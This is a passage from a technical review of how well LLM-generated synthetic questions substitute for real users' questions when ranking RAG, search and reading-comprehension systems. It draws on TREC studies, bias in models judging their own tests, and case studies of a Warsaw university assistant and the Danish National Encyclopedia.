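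The form of the reference answers can't fully explain the disagreement, because faithfulness and answer relevance don't use them and also agreed poorly in experiment B. The researchers infer that differences between the questions are enough to change which model looks best. Noise could produce the same result if the models' scores were close.

All of this is inferred from a pattern, since the researchers never varied the mismatch itself. One test would keep the synthetic questions, have a model rewrite the reference answers to the length of the human ones, and check whether τ rises. Another would keep the human references and reword only the questions. Either test would reuse existing answers or systems and show which part of the mismatch matters.

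### Whether the questions favour the model that wrote them

GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and was also one of the models in experiment B. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic sets may therefore favour GPT-4o's style.

Favouritism towards GPT-4o can explain at most part of the difference between the two rankings. If it were the only cause, GPT-4o would move up and the other four models would keep their order. Even a jump from last place to first would reverse only four of the ten pairs, giving a τ of 0.2. If the questions favoured all three OpenAI models, at most six pairs would reverse, giving a τ of −0.2. On Sales, with four models, neither kind of favouritism can push τ below 0. With ROUGE-L, τ is −0.60 on ASQA and −1.00 on Sales, well below these limits, so something else must also have reordered the models.

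Other researchers have measured this bias directly, though not in RAG systems. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests and then take them. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a panel of models, and compared the result on the model's own test with the result on a human one. The ratio was 0.103 higher on its own test in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding. To find the cause, they isolated three possible sources:

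| Source of the advantage | How the researchers isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | The model rewords human questions; the answer key stays human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topic | The model writes the questions; another model rewords them and supplies the key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answer key | The questions stay human; the model supplies the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

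The three parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap. Still, most of the advantage comes from a model making the same mistake in both the answer key and its own answer. Style accounts for 15% of the sum in mathematics and 9% in language understanding. When the models reworded one another's questions to remove any single style, the overall bias in mathematics fell only from 0.121 to 0.107.

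Answers to these tasks are right or wrong however a model phrases them. In a RAG test scored with ROUGE-L, the score also depends on the style of the reference answer, an effect Yuan and colleagues couldn't measure. But wrong answer keys are probably rarer in RAG tests, because the model that writes the questions is given the source document.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote the test texts and judged the translations. To separate the two roles, the researchers also scored the translations with an independent metric. For texts in less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, a model then ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own test set than on the others' sets. When the model was also the judge, this advantage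 grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

For English texts, models gained almost no advantage from writing the test. The researchers attribute the difference between languages to proficiency, since models fall back on their own repetitive phrases in languages they know less well. In a separate experiment with open-ended English prompts, Gemini and Claude barely favoured themselves, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other two models ranked it. The models were also the judges in that experiment, so the bias may come from the judging. These results suggest that GPT-4o's authorship had at most a modest effect on an English RAG test.

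In search evaluation, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) reports a bias towards systems built on the same model as the test collection. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test set of artificial patient records, compares test data written by different models, which the Pegasystems study did not do, although the models wrote documents and not questions. Its developers had GPT 5.3 rewrite Kimi's records for 100 patients, then tested Kimi 2.5 Thinking, GPT 5.3, Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 on both versions. The four models ranked the same or nearly the same on three of four tasks. On the fourth, retrieval, the ranking changed considerably, but the models' scores were close. The score changes gave no evidence that a model does better on records it wrote itself.

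### Results with newer models

All the answering models in experiment B date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect of using current ones is hard to predict. Current models follow length instructions more reliably, so a prompt that fixes answer length could remove one source of disagreement. But strong models may be closer to one another in quality, which would make their order more sensitive to noise.

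In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran nine retrieval systems on human and synthetic questions about IBM support notes (from TechQA) and fictional company policies (from RepLiQA). Three were ordinary search systems that used BM25, embeddings or both. The other six were agents that search repeatedly and choose the evidence themselves, built from two agent frameworks and the models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the synthetic questions, so no agent was tested on questions from its own model.

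Both kinds of test set ranked the agents above ordinary search, but they differed on model size. Across 12 comparisons (three pairs of models, two frameworks and two collections), the larger model was reliably ahead in all 12 on the synthetic questions but in only 4 on the human questions.

The human questions were often too easy to separate the systems. On RepLiQA, every system in a panel of 12 found all the reference documents for 91% of the human questions, compared with 12% of the synthetic ones. Van Elburg and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the synthetic questions were generated differently. Sharma and colleagues ask for questions that need several passages and have the model revise questions that share too many words with their source, whereas the Pegasystems prompt only asked for questions about a document. Synthetic questions can evidently be easier or harder than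 human ones, depending on how a team generates them.

The researchers assumed that larger models are better and counted a comparison as a success when the larger model did better, so the 12 clear results don't show that the synthetic ranking is the right one for users. Most of the human comparisons were inconclusive, so they can neither confirm nor contradict the synthetic order. The study also scores only the passages that a system selects, not the written answer, so it doesn't test whether answer form matters.

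Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared five retrieval methods on an assistant for the Danish National Encyclopedia. They used 1,000 logged user queries and 3,000 synthetic ones in three styles: GPT-5.2's raw output, and that output rewritten as keywords or as natural questions. One of the methods, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and searches with that answer's embedding. HyDE found documents for 86.4% of the real queries and hybrid search for 72.2%, a gap of 14.2 points. On the synthetic keyword queries, the gap was 32.9 points.

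HyDE is slow, so the researchers also tried a cascade that starts with hybrid search and calls a language model only when the search finds nothing. On a quality scale from 1 to 5, the results against using HyDE for every query were as follows:

| Queries | Cascade compared with HyDE |
|---|---|
| Real users | +0.140 |
| Synthetic, natural questions | +0.010 |
| Synthetic, raw output | −0.048 |
| Synthetic, keywords | −0.139 |

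A team with only the raw or keyword queries would have chosen the slower method, which does worse for its users. The keyword queries were the worst substitute for real ones, even though they were meant to imitate short searches, because their vocabulary was richer.

The paper's headline comparison is less convincing. It states that synthetic queries imply that language-model help is needed in over 90% of cases, against 27.8% for real queries. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. By the same rule, the paper's figures give roughly 40% for synthetic keyword queries, which is still a substantial difference but much smaller than the headline one.

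Its scoring also resembles that of the Pegasystems study, since a query for which the system finds nothing gets the lowest possible score. Whether the system found any documents explained 69% to 83% of the variation in quality, which makes it more plausible that refusals drove much of the agreement in experiment A. Kucia and Gawlik also found that, for a university chatbot, a slower hybrid retriever performed best on synthetic questions, but its word-matching part didn't help with students' short questions.

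Neither *CoverSynth* nor *The Coverage Illusion* repeats experiment B. Repeating it would require several current answering models, a score for the answers they write, and both synthetic and human questions about the same documents. Ten models would form 45 pairs, so swapping two models next to each other in the ranking would lower τ by only 0.04, compared with 0.2 in the original experiment. Having two different models write the synthetic questions would also show directly whether either one does better on the questions it wrote.

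## Synthetic queries in search and reading-comprehension evaluation

Van Elburg and colleagues compared only four or five RAG systems at a time. Research on the two tasks that RAG combines, finding passages and reading them, offers more evidence. The search experiments rank about 30 or 40 systems at once, and the reading experiment tests the same models on human and synthetic questions about the same kind of passage. None of these experiments tests a complete RAG system.

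### Web search with queries from GPT-4 and T5

TREC is a series of evaluation exercises in which research groups run their search systems on shared queries. In 2023, one of its tracks mixed synthetic queries with queries that people had typed into Bing. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, describe how they made the synthetic ones:

1. They drew 1,000 passages at random from a collection of 138 million web passages.
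2. GPT-4 scored the quality of each passage, and they dropped the low scorers, such as passages about a "she" whom the text never names.
3. GPT-4 and T5, a much smaller model trained on search queries, each wrote one query for every remaining passage.
4. Professional assessors removed queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. They kept 18 of 49 GPT-4 queries and 13 of 48 T5 queries.

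The test set had 82 queries, of which 51 were human and 31 were generated by T5 or GPT-4. GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words, compared with 5.8 for the human queries and 5.7 for T5's. The assessors used a four-point scale to grade the passages that the systems found for each query.

Step 4 removed two thirds of the synthetic queries, and most RAG teams skip it. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), the track's official report, also notes that finding usable synthetic queries took human effort. The results below therefore apply to synthetic queries that experts had already sorted.

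Rahmani and colleagues ranked 31 systems on the human queries with human judgements, and compared that ranking with three others:

| How they judged results for the synthetic queries | τ with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Assessors graded the passages | 0.815 |
| GPT-4 graded the passages | 0.857 |
| Only the passage behind the query counted as relevant | 0.157 |

The official report gives 0.849 for the first comparison. A τ of 0.815 means that the two sets of queries order about 91% of system pairs the same way. This τ is below the usual threshold of 0.9, but that threshold assumes that the queries are fixed.

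The last row is the most worrying for RAG, because many synthetic RAG test sets count only the source passage as correct. On average, each synthetic query had about 40 passages that assessors rated highly or perfectly relevant, and a system that ranked any of the others first got no credit. Chance probably also explains part of the low figure, because most systems get very few hits on 31 queries with one correct passage each. A company's collection will rarely have 40 good passages for one question, but it may well have three or four, especially if its chunks overlap. Having a language model grade the retrieved passages avoids the problem, and here it restored the agreement.

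GPT-4's grades can rank systems in a similar order to people's grades without matching them closely, because errors that affect all systems about equally don't change their order. On the synthetic queries, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the assessors was only 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Separating synthetic queries from synthetic judgements

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* uses the same 82 queries to examine how much each synthetic component raises scores. Each of the 35 submitted systems has two scores per query, one from the assessors and one from GPT-4, for a total of 5,740 scores.

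The researchers fit a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a baseline, a fixed amount for each property that applies (such as "GPT-4 wrote this query"), an amount specific to the system, and random error. The system-specific amount accounts for some systems being better than others. An interaction term is an extra amount added only when two properties occur together. Each estimate shows how much a property changes the score if the other properties stay the same.

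These are the main estimates for nDCG, which rewards relevant passages near the top:

| Property | Change in nDCG |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 judged the passages | +0.207 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 |
| GPT-4 did both (added to the two rows above) | −0.040 |

Having GPT-4 judge the passages raises scores about three and a half times as much as having it write the query. Doing both raises them by 0.226. The effect of GPT-4's judging varies with the length and difficulty of the query, so a team can't correct for it by simply subtracting 0.207. On mean average precision, another measure of how high the relevant passages rank, GPT-4's judging raises scores by 0.069 and its query writing by 0.030.

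The 0.059 estimate is less certain than its tiny p-value would lead a reader to think. The model compares GPT-4's queries with all the others, including the 13 from T5. It also includes an effect for each system but not for each query, so it treats 70 scores on one query as if they were largely independent, when the estimate effectively depends on 18 queries.

The model can't show whether GPT-4's queries favour systems that use GPT models. It has a term for who wrote the query and terms for the type of system, but no term for their interaction, so the estimated effect of a GPT-4 query is the same for every type of system.

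The claim of favouritism rests instead on scatter plots of each system's score on human and synthetic queries. The 2025 paper concludes from them that GPT-based systems consistently benefit from GPT-4's queries. A year earlier, Rahmani and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, had found little or no such bias in the same track's data, and the official report found no clear evidence of it either. Systems of every type scored higher on synthetic queries, so a GPT-based system's higher score is evidence of favouritism only if it gained more than the other systems did. Adding the missing term would test this directly, although 18 queries might be too few for a clear result.

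The model gives mixed results on whether GPT-4 as a judge favours GPT-based systems. GPT-4's judgments gave these systems an extra 0.032 on mean average precision, but systems that combined GPT and T5 lost 0.027. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero on nDCG.

The paper concludes that synthetic data can distort absolute scores considerably but has less effect on comparisons between systems. The τ values support this for retrievers, provided that someone grades the passages and removes bad queries. A RAG team could reasonably use such a set to choose a retriever, but shouldn't report the score as an estimate of what users will experience. These results don't cover the answers that a RAG system writes.

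### Searching for something whose name one has forgotten

In a tip-of-the-tongue search, people describe something they know but can't name. In one real query, someone describes a black-and-white film in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle (the answer is *Another Fine Mess*).

In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026) had language models write queries of this kind for the Wikipedia articles behind 100 existing queries. Word matching, embedding search and a language model asked to name the article did about as well on the new queries as on the originals, except that embedding search found significantly more of the right articles in its top 1,000 results with the originals. The paper also reports a τ above 0.77, but this compares the values in the queries' embeddings, not two rankings of systems.

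The study by Zhou and colleagues seems to show mainly that synthetic queries resemble other synthetic queries, so it supports their use less strongly than it first appears. Its 100 original queries come from TREC's 2024 tip-of-the-tongue test set, in which GPT-4o wrote 450 of the 600 queries using a prompt that Zhou and colleagues later adapted. BM25's top 1,000 results contained the right article for 81% of the originals, but for only 45% of the queries in two sets made up entirely of real forum posts.

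The work behind that prompt is more informative. He, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation*, ranked 40 retrieval systems on real forum posts about films and on GPT-4o's queries about the same films. They tried 13 combinations of prompt and settings, including these:

| Prompt | Summary of the film's Wikipedia page included? | τ with the human ranking (nDCG) |
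|---|---|---|
| Role-play as a searcher, with six example queries | No | 0.20 |
| Writing assistant, with nine rules | No | 0.31 |
| Role-play, with six example queries | Yes | 0.44 |
| Writing assistant, with nine rules | Yes | 0.51 |
| Role-play, with 14 rules | Yes | 0.67 |
| Role-play, with seven compulsory and seven optional rules | Yes | 0.72 |

The same model generated all of these queries about the same films, yet τ ranged from 0.20 to 0.72. The last two prompts used the same temperature and differed mainly in how they grouped the rules.

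The τ of 0.72 is probably slightly inflated, because He and colleagues chose that prompt for its results on these films and included systems they had deliberately damaged, which would rank low on any reasonable test set. When they applied the method to other topics, τ was 0.70 for landmarks and 0.57 for people, based on only 22 and 70 real queries.

TREC then used a general version of the prompt in 2025. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), the test set had 172 real forum posts, 300 synthetic queries and 150 queries by TREC assessors, who wrote a query whenever they recognised a film, place or celebrity in a picture but couldn't recall the name. The synthetic queries ranked the submitted systems much as the forum posts did (τ = 0.847). The assessors' queries agreed with the forum posts less well (τ = 0.703), so in this case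 language models were a better substitute for real searchers than people in an artificial situation were. However, the systems' nDCG scores ranged from 0 to 0.68, and large gaps are easy for any test set to reproduce.

Agreement was less reliable outside English. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranked 27 systems in each of three languages. The average τ across three measures was 0.65 to 0.74 for queries about the full range of Chinese articles, 0.71 to 0.74 for Korean and only 0.45 to 0.55 for Japanese, depending on the language of the prompt. Some of the "real" queries were machine translations from English, because the researchers couldn't find enough posts in every language.

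In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps, who took part in the 2025 track, deleted phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the queries before running BM25. This raised nDCG by 25.4% on the mostly synthetic 2024 set, but by only 2.7% on the 2025 test set. On the two sets of real forum posts, the gains were about 12% and 8%, and neither was statistically significant. The models that wrote the synthetic queries had been told to sound uncertain, and they filled the queries with phrases that were easy to remove.

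Sotic and Kamps also used embeddings to reorder BM25's top 100 results. The share of queries with the right article in the top ten fell from 52.2% to 38.3% on the 2024 set but rose from 18.2% to 20.1% on the 2025 set, so a different method did better on each. They present this as a contrast between simulated and human queries, but nearly half of the 2025 queries are also synthetic. The rise is only about 12 queries, and on nDCG the reordered results were slightly worse than BM25's on the 2025 set too. The difference between the two sets may be due as much to topics and prompts as to who wrote the queries.

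Three things separate this task from web search, and the first two probably explain why its synthetic queries can do so well:

- Each query has exactly one right article, so counting only the source as correct is accurate. In the web-search data, the same rule brought τ down to 0.157.
- He and colleagues had real queries and used them to choose the prompt.
- The prompt forbids the model to name the item, whereas most prompts for RAG questions encourage specific names.

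The second point is the hardest for a RAG team to copy, because a team without human questions can write a prompt that looks sensible but can't tell whether the resulting τ would be nearer 0.20 or 0.72.

### Reading tests rewritten by a language model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP has questions that require counting, arithmetic or comparison. CondaQA has questions about the implications of negated statements, and pairs each question with the original passage and three edited ones. In one CondaQA example, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, so the correct answer to whether he could still use it changes from yes to no.

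#### Checking that the questions were valid

A CondaQA question counted as valid if it was about an implication of the negated statement. A DROP question had to require reasoning over the passage and not be answerable directly from it. One researcher checked 16 outputs from each promising prompt. The instructions originally written for crowdworkers made poor prompts, with at most 25% of CondaQA questions and 62.5% of DROP questions valid.

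The researchers then wrote their own prompts, had the model generate eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each of which was another model call. In larger samples of about 100, 72.8% of CondaQA questions and 88.7% of DROP questions were valid. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% on its sample of 16, so checking a few questions is not a reliable test of a prompt.

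Sixteen language-technology researchers compared human and synthetic questions in random order. They judged 64.5% of the synthetic CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones, and slightly more often preferred the synthetic question. The same was true of DROP questions. For DROP's edited questions, however, they more often preferred the human version. Gill and colleagues suspect that the synthetic material did well because it was simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

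To collect reference answers, the researchers had three crowdworkers answer each valid synthetic question and kept the question if two of them agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, or about $1.40 each, and the comparison study cost another $256. Gill and colleagues describe generation as orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourcing, but checking the questions still took money and labor, including one researcher's reading of 421 questions and 926 edits.

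#### How much easier the synthetic versions were

Five models then took both versions. The CondaQA columns show accuracy on the unedited passages, and the DROP columns show word-level F1:

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, synthetic | DROP, human | DROP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
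| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the synthetic questions than on the human ones, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. On DROP, the five models rank in the same order on both sets (τ = 1) despite the large difference in difficulty. On CondaQA, where the gap is much smaller, GPT-4o moves from last place to first and τ is −0.2. Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't yet reliably replace human ones, even for comparing models.

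The CondaQA result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. The synthetic set had only 59 questions, so the gap between the lowest score, 76.3, and the highest, 84.1, is about five questions. In a second run, the researchers gave each passage its own chat instead of putting all versions of a passage in one. On the human questions, GPT-4o rose from last place to second, and the τ between the human rankings from the two runs was only 0.3. Because the human ranking changed so much between runs, comparing it with the synthetic ranking can't show much about whether the two tests agree.

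The DROP gap may be exaggerated too, because the human questions in this comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them, 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 from the whole human test set, and 84.8 on the synthetic version. The synthetic questions may therefore be easier than the human questions in this comparison but about as hard as DROP in general.

There are still signs that the model's questions are less demanding. In CondaQA they averaged 18 words and the human ones 27, whereas in web search GPT-4 wrote longer queries than people did. For example, one passage describes a pole star that is barely visible on a clear night. The human question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. GPT-4 Turbo's question is whether the star would be reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, and the answer follows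 almost directly from the passage.

The firmest lesson for RAG is that filtering questions for answerability and expert approval can still leave ones that are too easy to separate good answering models from mediocre ones. These results don't show whether such questions are also easier than users' questions, because the human tests were made difficult on purpose. DROP's crowdworkers, for example, had to write questions that an existing model got wrong, which someone asking a company's assistant about parental leave isn't trying to do. The tests also supply the right passage and expect short answers such as "yes" or a number, so they can't show how models behave when the retriever returns the wrong chunk, or whether long reference answers would rank models differently from short ones.

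## Two systems tested with questions from their own users

In the search and reading experiments, the human questions came from web searchers, forum users, crowdworkers and assessors, not from people using the systems under test. Two studies from 2026 compare synthetic questions with questions from a system's own users, over the same documents. Kucia and Gawlik studied the student assistant at Warsaw University of Technology, and Hussain and Nielbo studied the Danish National Encyclopedia. In both studies, the synthetic questions misrepresented how retrieval methods compared, making word matching look too useful in Warsaw and not useful enough in Denmark.

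### A student assistant in Warsaw

The Warsaw assistant answers questions about timetables, scholarships, syllabuses and administrative procedures from a faculty's web pages and PDF documents. Kucia and Gawlik generated the synthetic questions with Google's Gemini Notebook at its default settings, as a practitioner in a hurry might. Two people who had assembled the document collection then matched each question from the student survey to the page that answers it. Each question had only one annotator, so the study does not measure how often annotators agree.

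| | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of the three largest topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Questions with no single source page | 0% | 49% |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the most requested page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share of the three most requested pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |

For the students, the last three rows cover only the 165 questions that have a source page. The synthetic set also has 165 source pages, by coincidence.

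Students ask about some topics far more than others. The academic calendar is the source page for a quarter of the questions that have one. Class schedules account for 27.0% of students' questions but 8.3% of the synthetic ones, while thesis procedures account for 1.2% of students' questions and 6.3% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic set has no questions in the academic calendar category.

Generating more questions wouldn't fix this. A random 165 of the synthetic questions already cover 93% of the topics in the full set, so further questions mostly add pages rather than topics. Kucia and Gawlik also checked whether the different sizes of the two sets could explain the gap in topics. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was 0.203 bits between the synthetic and student sets, but averaged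 only 0.016 bits between the full synthetic set and random samples of 165 questions from it.

The researchers then tested three retriever set-ups. All use the same embedding model, but they run on two different databases, and one adds BM25 for hybrid search. The last row of the table is a fixed list of the most requested pages, returned for every question.

| Set-up | Hit@1, synthetic | Hit@1, students | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, students | Seconds per query |
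|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, ChromaDB | 0.532 | 0.321 | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Embedding search, Qdrant | 0.555 | 0.315 | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid search, Qdrant | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Most requested pages every time | 0.055 | 0.253 | 0.233 | 0.545 | |

Every set-up scored about 30 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the synthetic ones. The drop remained significant after the researchers controlled for topic and appeared in six of the seven largest shared topics, so the difference in topics doesn't explain it. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page and the synthetic questions were too elaborate.

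The fixed list scores as well on Hit@5 as the best retriever. With three results it scores 0.444, slightly below the retrievers' 0.461 to 0.497, and it is clearly behind only with one. The comparison favors the list, because whoever picks its pages knows which ones the test questions need. Still, a Hit@5 of 0.545 is weak evidence that a retriever works when a list of five links could match it. On the synthetic questions, which spread over many pages, all three retrievers score far higher than the list. The synthetic set is therefore better for testing whether a retriever can find any given page in the collection, but worse for showing how well it will find the few pages that students need.

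#### Whether the ranking reversed

Kucia and Gawlik report that hybrid search is best on the synthetic questions, but embedding search on the same database is best on the students' questions. This reversal is very weak evidence, because scores of 0.527 and 0.545 on 165 questions are 87 and 90 hits. With a difference of only three hits, another survey could easily go the other way.

The firmer finding is that hybrid search loses its advantage on the students' questions. On the synthetic questions, it beats embedding search on the same database by 4.7 points, or about 87 of 1,851 questions. With the same lead on the students' questions, it would have had about 98 hits instead of 87. It leads there by one question on Hit@1, but trails by six on Hit@3 and by one on Hit@10. A team that chose it from the synthetic scores would have ended up with a slower system and no visible gain.

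On the students' questions, hybrid search has the same scores as the ChromaDB set-up on all five reported measures, even though the two run on different databases and differ by 7.6 points on the synthetic Hit@5. This may be a coincidence, since the set-ups share an embedding model and the sample is small. It could also be a copying error, in which case the hybrid score on students' questions would be unknown.

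The paper also overstates how much word matching slows search when it describes hybrid search as eight times slower than the fastest set-up. Most of the slowdown comes from the database. Embedding search takes 4.8 times as long on Qdrant as on ChromaDB, and adding BM25 multiplies the time by a further 1.7.

### Questions that no single page answers

The annotators found no single source page for 157 of the 322 students' questions. These fall into three groups, which call for different responses:

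- Some need live data that the collection doesn't hold, so the assistant should look elsewhere or refer the student to another service.
- Some depend on the student's own circumstances, so the assistant needs access to personal records or a member of staff.
- Some are too vague to match to one document, so the assistant should ask what the student means.

Kucia and Gawlik don't report the size of each group. The 49% is therefore not the share of questions the assistant should refuse, and some of the vague ones may have good answers in the collection.

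The missing pages are concentrated in the two topics students ask about most. Only 47% of the questions on class schedules have a source page, and only 30% of those on syllabuses and electives do. Every question on the academic calendar has one. A retrieval test built from the students' own questions would therefore still leave out much of what they want to know.

The best retriever found the right page for 90 of the 322 questions, or 28%. It missed the page for another 75, so it succeeded on 55% of the 165 questions that had a source page. The other 157 had no source page, and whether the assistant handles them well depends on when it declines, asks a clarifying question or refers the student elsewhere. Kucia and Gawlik didn't test the assistant's answers.

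Developers can make unanswerable questions artificially. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) pairs questions with five irrelevant documents and measures how often a model recognises that it can't answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) instead removes the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. An agent using hybrid search then declined to answer 76.7% of the time on average and gave a wrong answer 12.8% of the time. Most of its other replies were correct even without the passages. An agent that searched with explicit logical conditions on words declined 82.8% of the time. The researchers think a failed word search is a clearer sign of missing evidence, because hybrid search keeps returning related passages that don't contain the answer.

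Students' questions are probably harder for a system to decline than either kind. If a student asks when their own class meets on Tuesday, the search will find a page about class schedules that doesn't contain the answer. A system is probably more likely to guess from that page than from five random documents. Removing passages comes closer to this situation because related passages stay in the collection, but every question in such a test is still one that a document used to answer.

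### The Danish National Encyclopedia

The Danish system searches about 240,000 articles and declines to answer when the search returns no documents. Hussain and Nielbo define coverage as the share of queries for which the system returns at least one document. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search always returns something, so the system presumably discards weak matches.

Three of the five methods they compared search directly: embedding search, embedding search with a re-ranker, and hybrid search. The other two call a language model before searching. In query expansion, the model adds related terms to the query. In HyDE, it writes a hypothetical answer, which is used for the search instead of the query. For the query "Human anatomy", HyDE's model would write something like a short encyclopedia entry, which resembles a real article much more than the two-word query does.

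An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, averaging faithfulness and answer relevance. Refusals always got 1, so a method's overall score follows from its coverage c and the average score q of the answers it did give:

score = c × q + (1 − c) × 1

On real queries, hybrid search scores 3.41 (c = 0.722, q = 4.335) and HyDE scores 3.94 (c = 0.864, q = 4.407). The q values of all five methods are within 0.12 of one another, so nearly all of HyDE's lead comes from refusing less often. The lead would be smaller if the system answered from the model's own knowledge when the search failed. If those answers scored 3 on average, for example, it would shrink from 0.54 to 0.25. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that their refusal policy makes coverage dominant.

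Their main text gives coverage for each method on real queries, and an appendix gives the lowest and highest number of answered queries across the sets:

| Method | Calls a language model before searching | Coverage, real queries | Coverage, synthetic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | No | 62.6% | 57.3% to 78.6% |
| Embedding search with re-ranker | No | 62.8% | 58.5% to 78.7% |
| Hybrid search | No | 72.2% | 62.3% to 79.4% |
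| Query expansion | Yes | 77.9% | 77.6% to 84.9% |
| HyDE | Yes | 86.4% | 93% to 95% |

HyDE had the highest coverage on every query set, so a team choosing among these five methods on coverage would have picked it with either synthetic or real questions. But the synthetic questions gave a misleading estimate of how much coverage HyDE adds, which determines whether it is worth the slower replies. A HyDE reply took 96 seconds from start to finish, compared with 37 for hybrid search.

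#### What the "over 90%" counts

The 27.8% of real queries that the paper counts as needing language-model help are those for which hybrid search found nothing. The paper doesn't derive its "over 90%" for synthetic queries, but the figure matches HyDE's coverage on the synthetic sets, which includes every query that hybrid search could also have handled. The equivalent figure for real queries would be 86.4%, so there is little difference between the real and synthetic queries.

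Two measures allow a fair comparison. The first is the share of queries for which hybrid search found nothing. The second is the share of all queries on which the best and worst methods differed by at least 1.5 points and the cheapest top-scoring method was query expansion or HyDE. This second share is calculated by multiplying the researchers' percentages.

| Query set | Average words | Hybrid search found nothing | A model-assisted method did best |
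|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 27.8% | 32% |
| Synthetic, raw output | 21.5 | between 21% and 38% | 42% |
| Synthetic, keywords | 6.5 | about 38% | 45% |
| Synthetic, natural questions | 14.4 | about 21% | 27% |

The synthetic figures in the third column are inferred from the ranges in the appendix and the time that faster search saved on each set. On both measures, real queries fall between the synthetic keywords and the synthetic natural questions. Synthetic queries therefore overstated the need for a language model in one style and understated it in the other.

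The gap in coverage between HyDE and hybrid search can also be compared fairly. It was more than twice as wide on the synthetic keywords as on real queries, but on the natural questions it must have been about 14 to 16 points, close to the real 14.2. The natural questions thus best reproduced the real gap, even though they were the least like the real queries in form. Well-formed sentences make up 97.5% of the natural questions, compared with 21% of the queries from the logs.

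The synthetic keywords failed even though their length was about right. Real users tend to name a topic, as in "Human anatomy", and 27% of their queries have three words or fewer, compared with 11% of the synthetic keywords. One synthetic example translates as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style". It has five or six words, like many real queries, but it adds descriptions where a user would probably type only "impressionism". The prompt for GPT-5.2 included real queries as models of style, but the raw output still averaged 21.5 words. GPT-3.5 Turbo then shortened it, using a prompt that asked for five to ten words and included no examples of real queries.

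#### Why calling the language model less often worked better

The natural questions reproduced the gap in coverage, but the cascade, which calls a language model only when hybrid search finds nothing, was almost level with HyDE on them. On real queries the cascade clearly beat HyDE, which was the most important result for the encyclopedia.

Most of the cascade's 0.14-point lead comes from the 722 real queries for which hybrid search found documents. Hybrid search and HyDE scored the same on 59.6% of them. Hybrid search was better on 21.2%, by an average of 2.0 points, and HyDE was better on 19.3%, by an average of 1.3 points. Over all 1,000 queries, the difference averages 0.12 points in favour of hybrid search. When the query is the name of an article, HyDE's made-up answer can pull the search towards neighbouring articles. Synthetic questions rarely consist of just a name, so this problem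 hardly shows up in a test that uses them.

Synthetic queries also affected an attempt to predict which method a query needs. About 72% of the queries that Hussain and Nielbo used for this were synthetic. Their best classifier sent more than 90% of another 5,000 real queries to HyDE, so it avoided almost none of HyDE's extra work. After retraining on real queries alone, it sent 13.4% to direct search. The cascade, which needs no training data, sent 72.2% to direct search.

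Language models both generated and scored the encyclopedia's answers. Three people also scored 100 of the answers, and their ranking of the methods agreed with the model judge's. The study covers one system in one language, and its real queries are bare strings from search logs, so its findings may not apply to an assistant that people talk to in full sentences.

### When word matching helps

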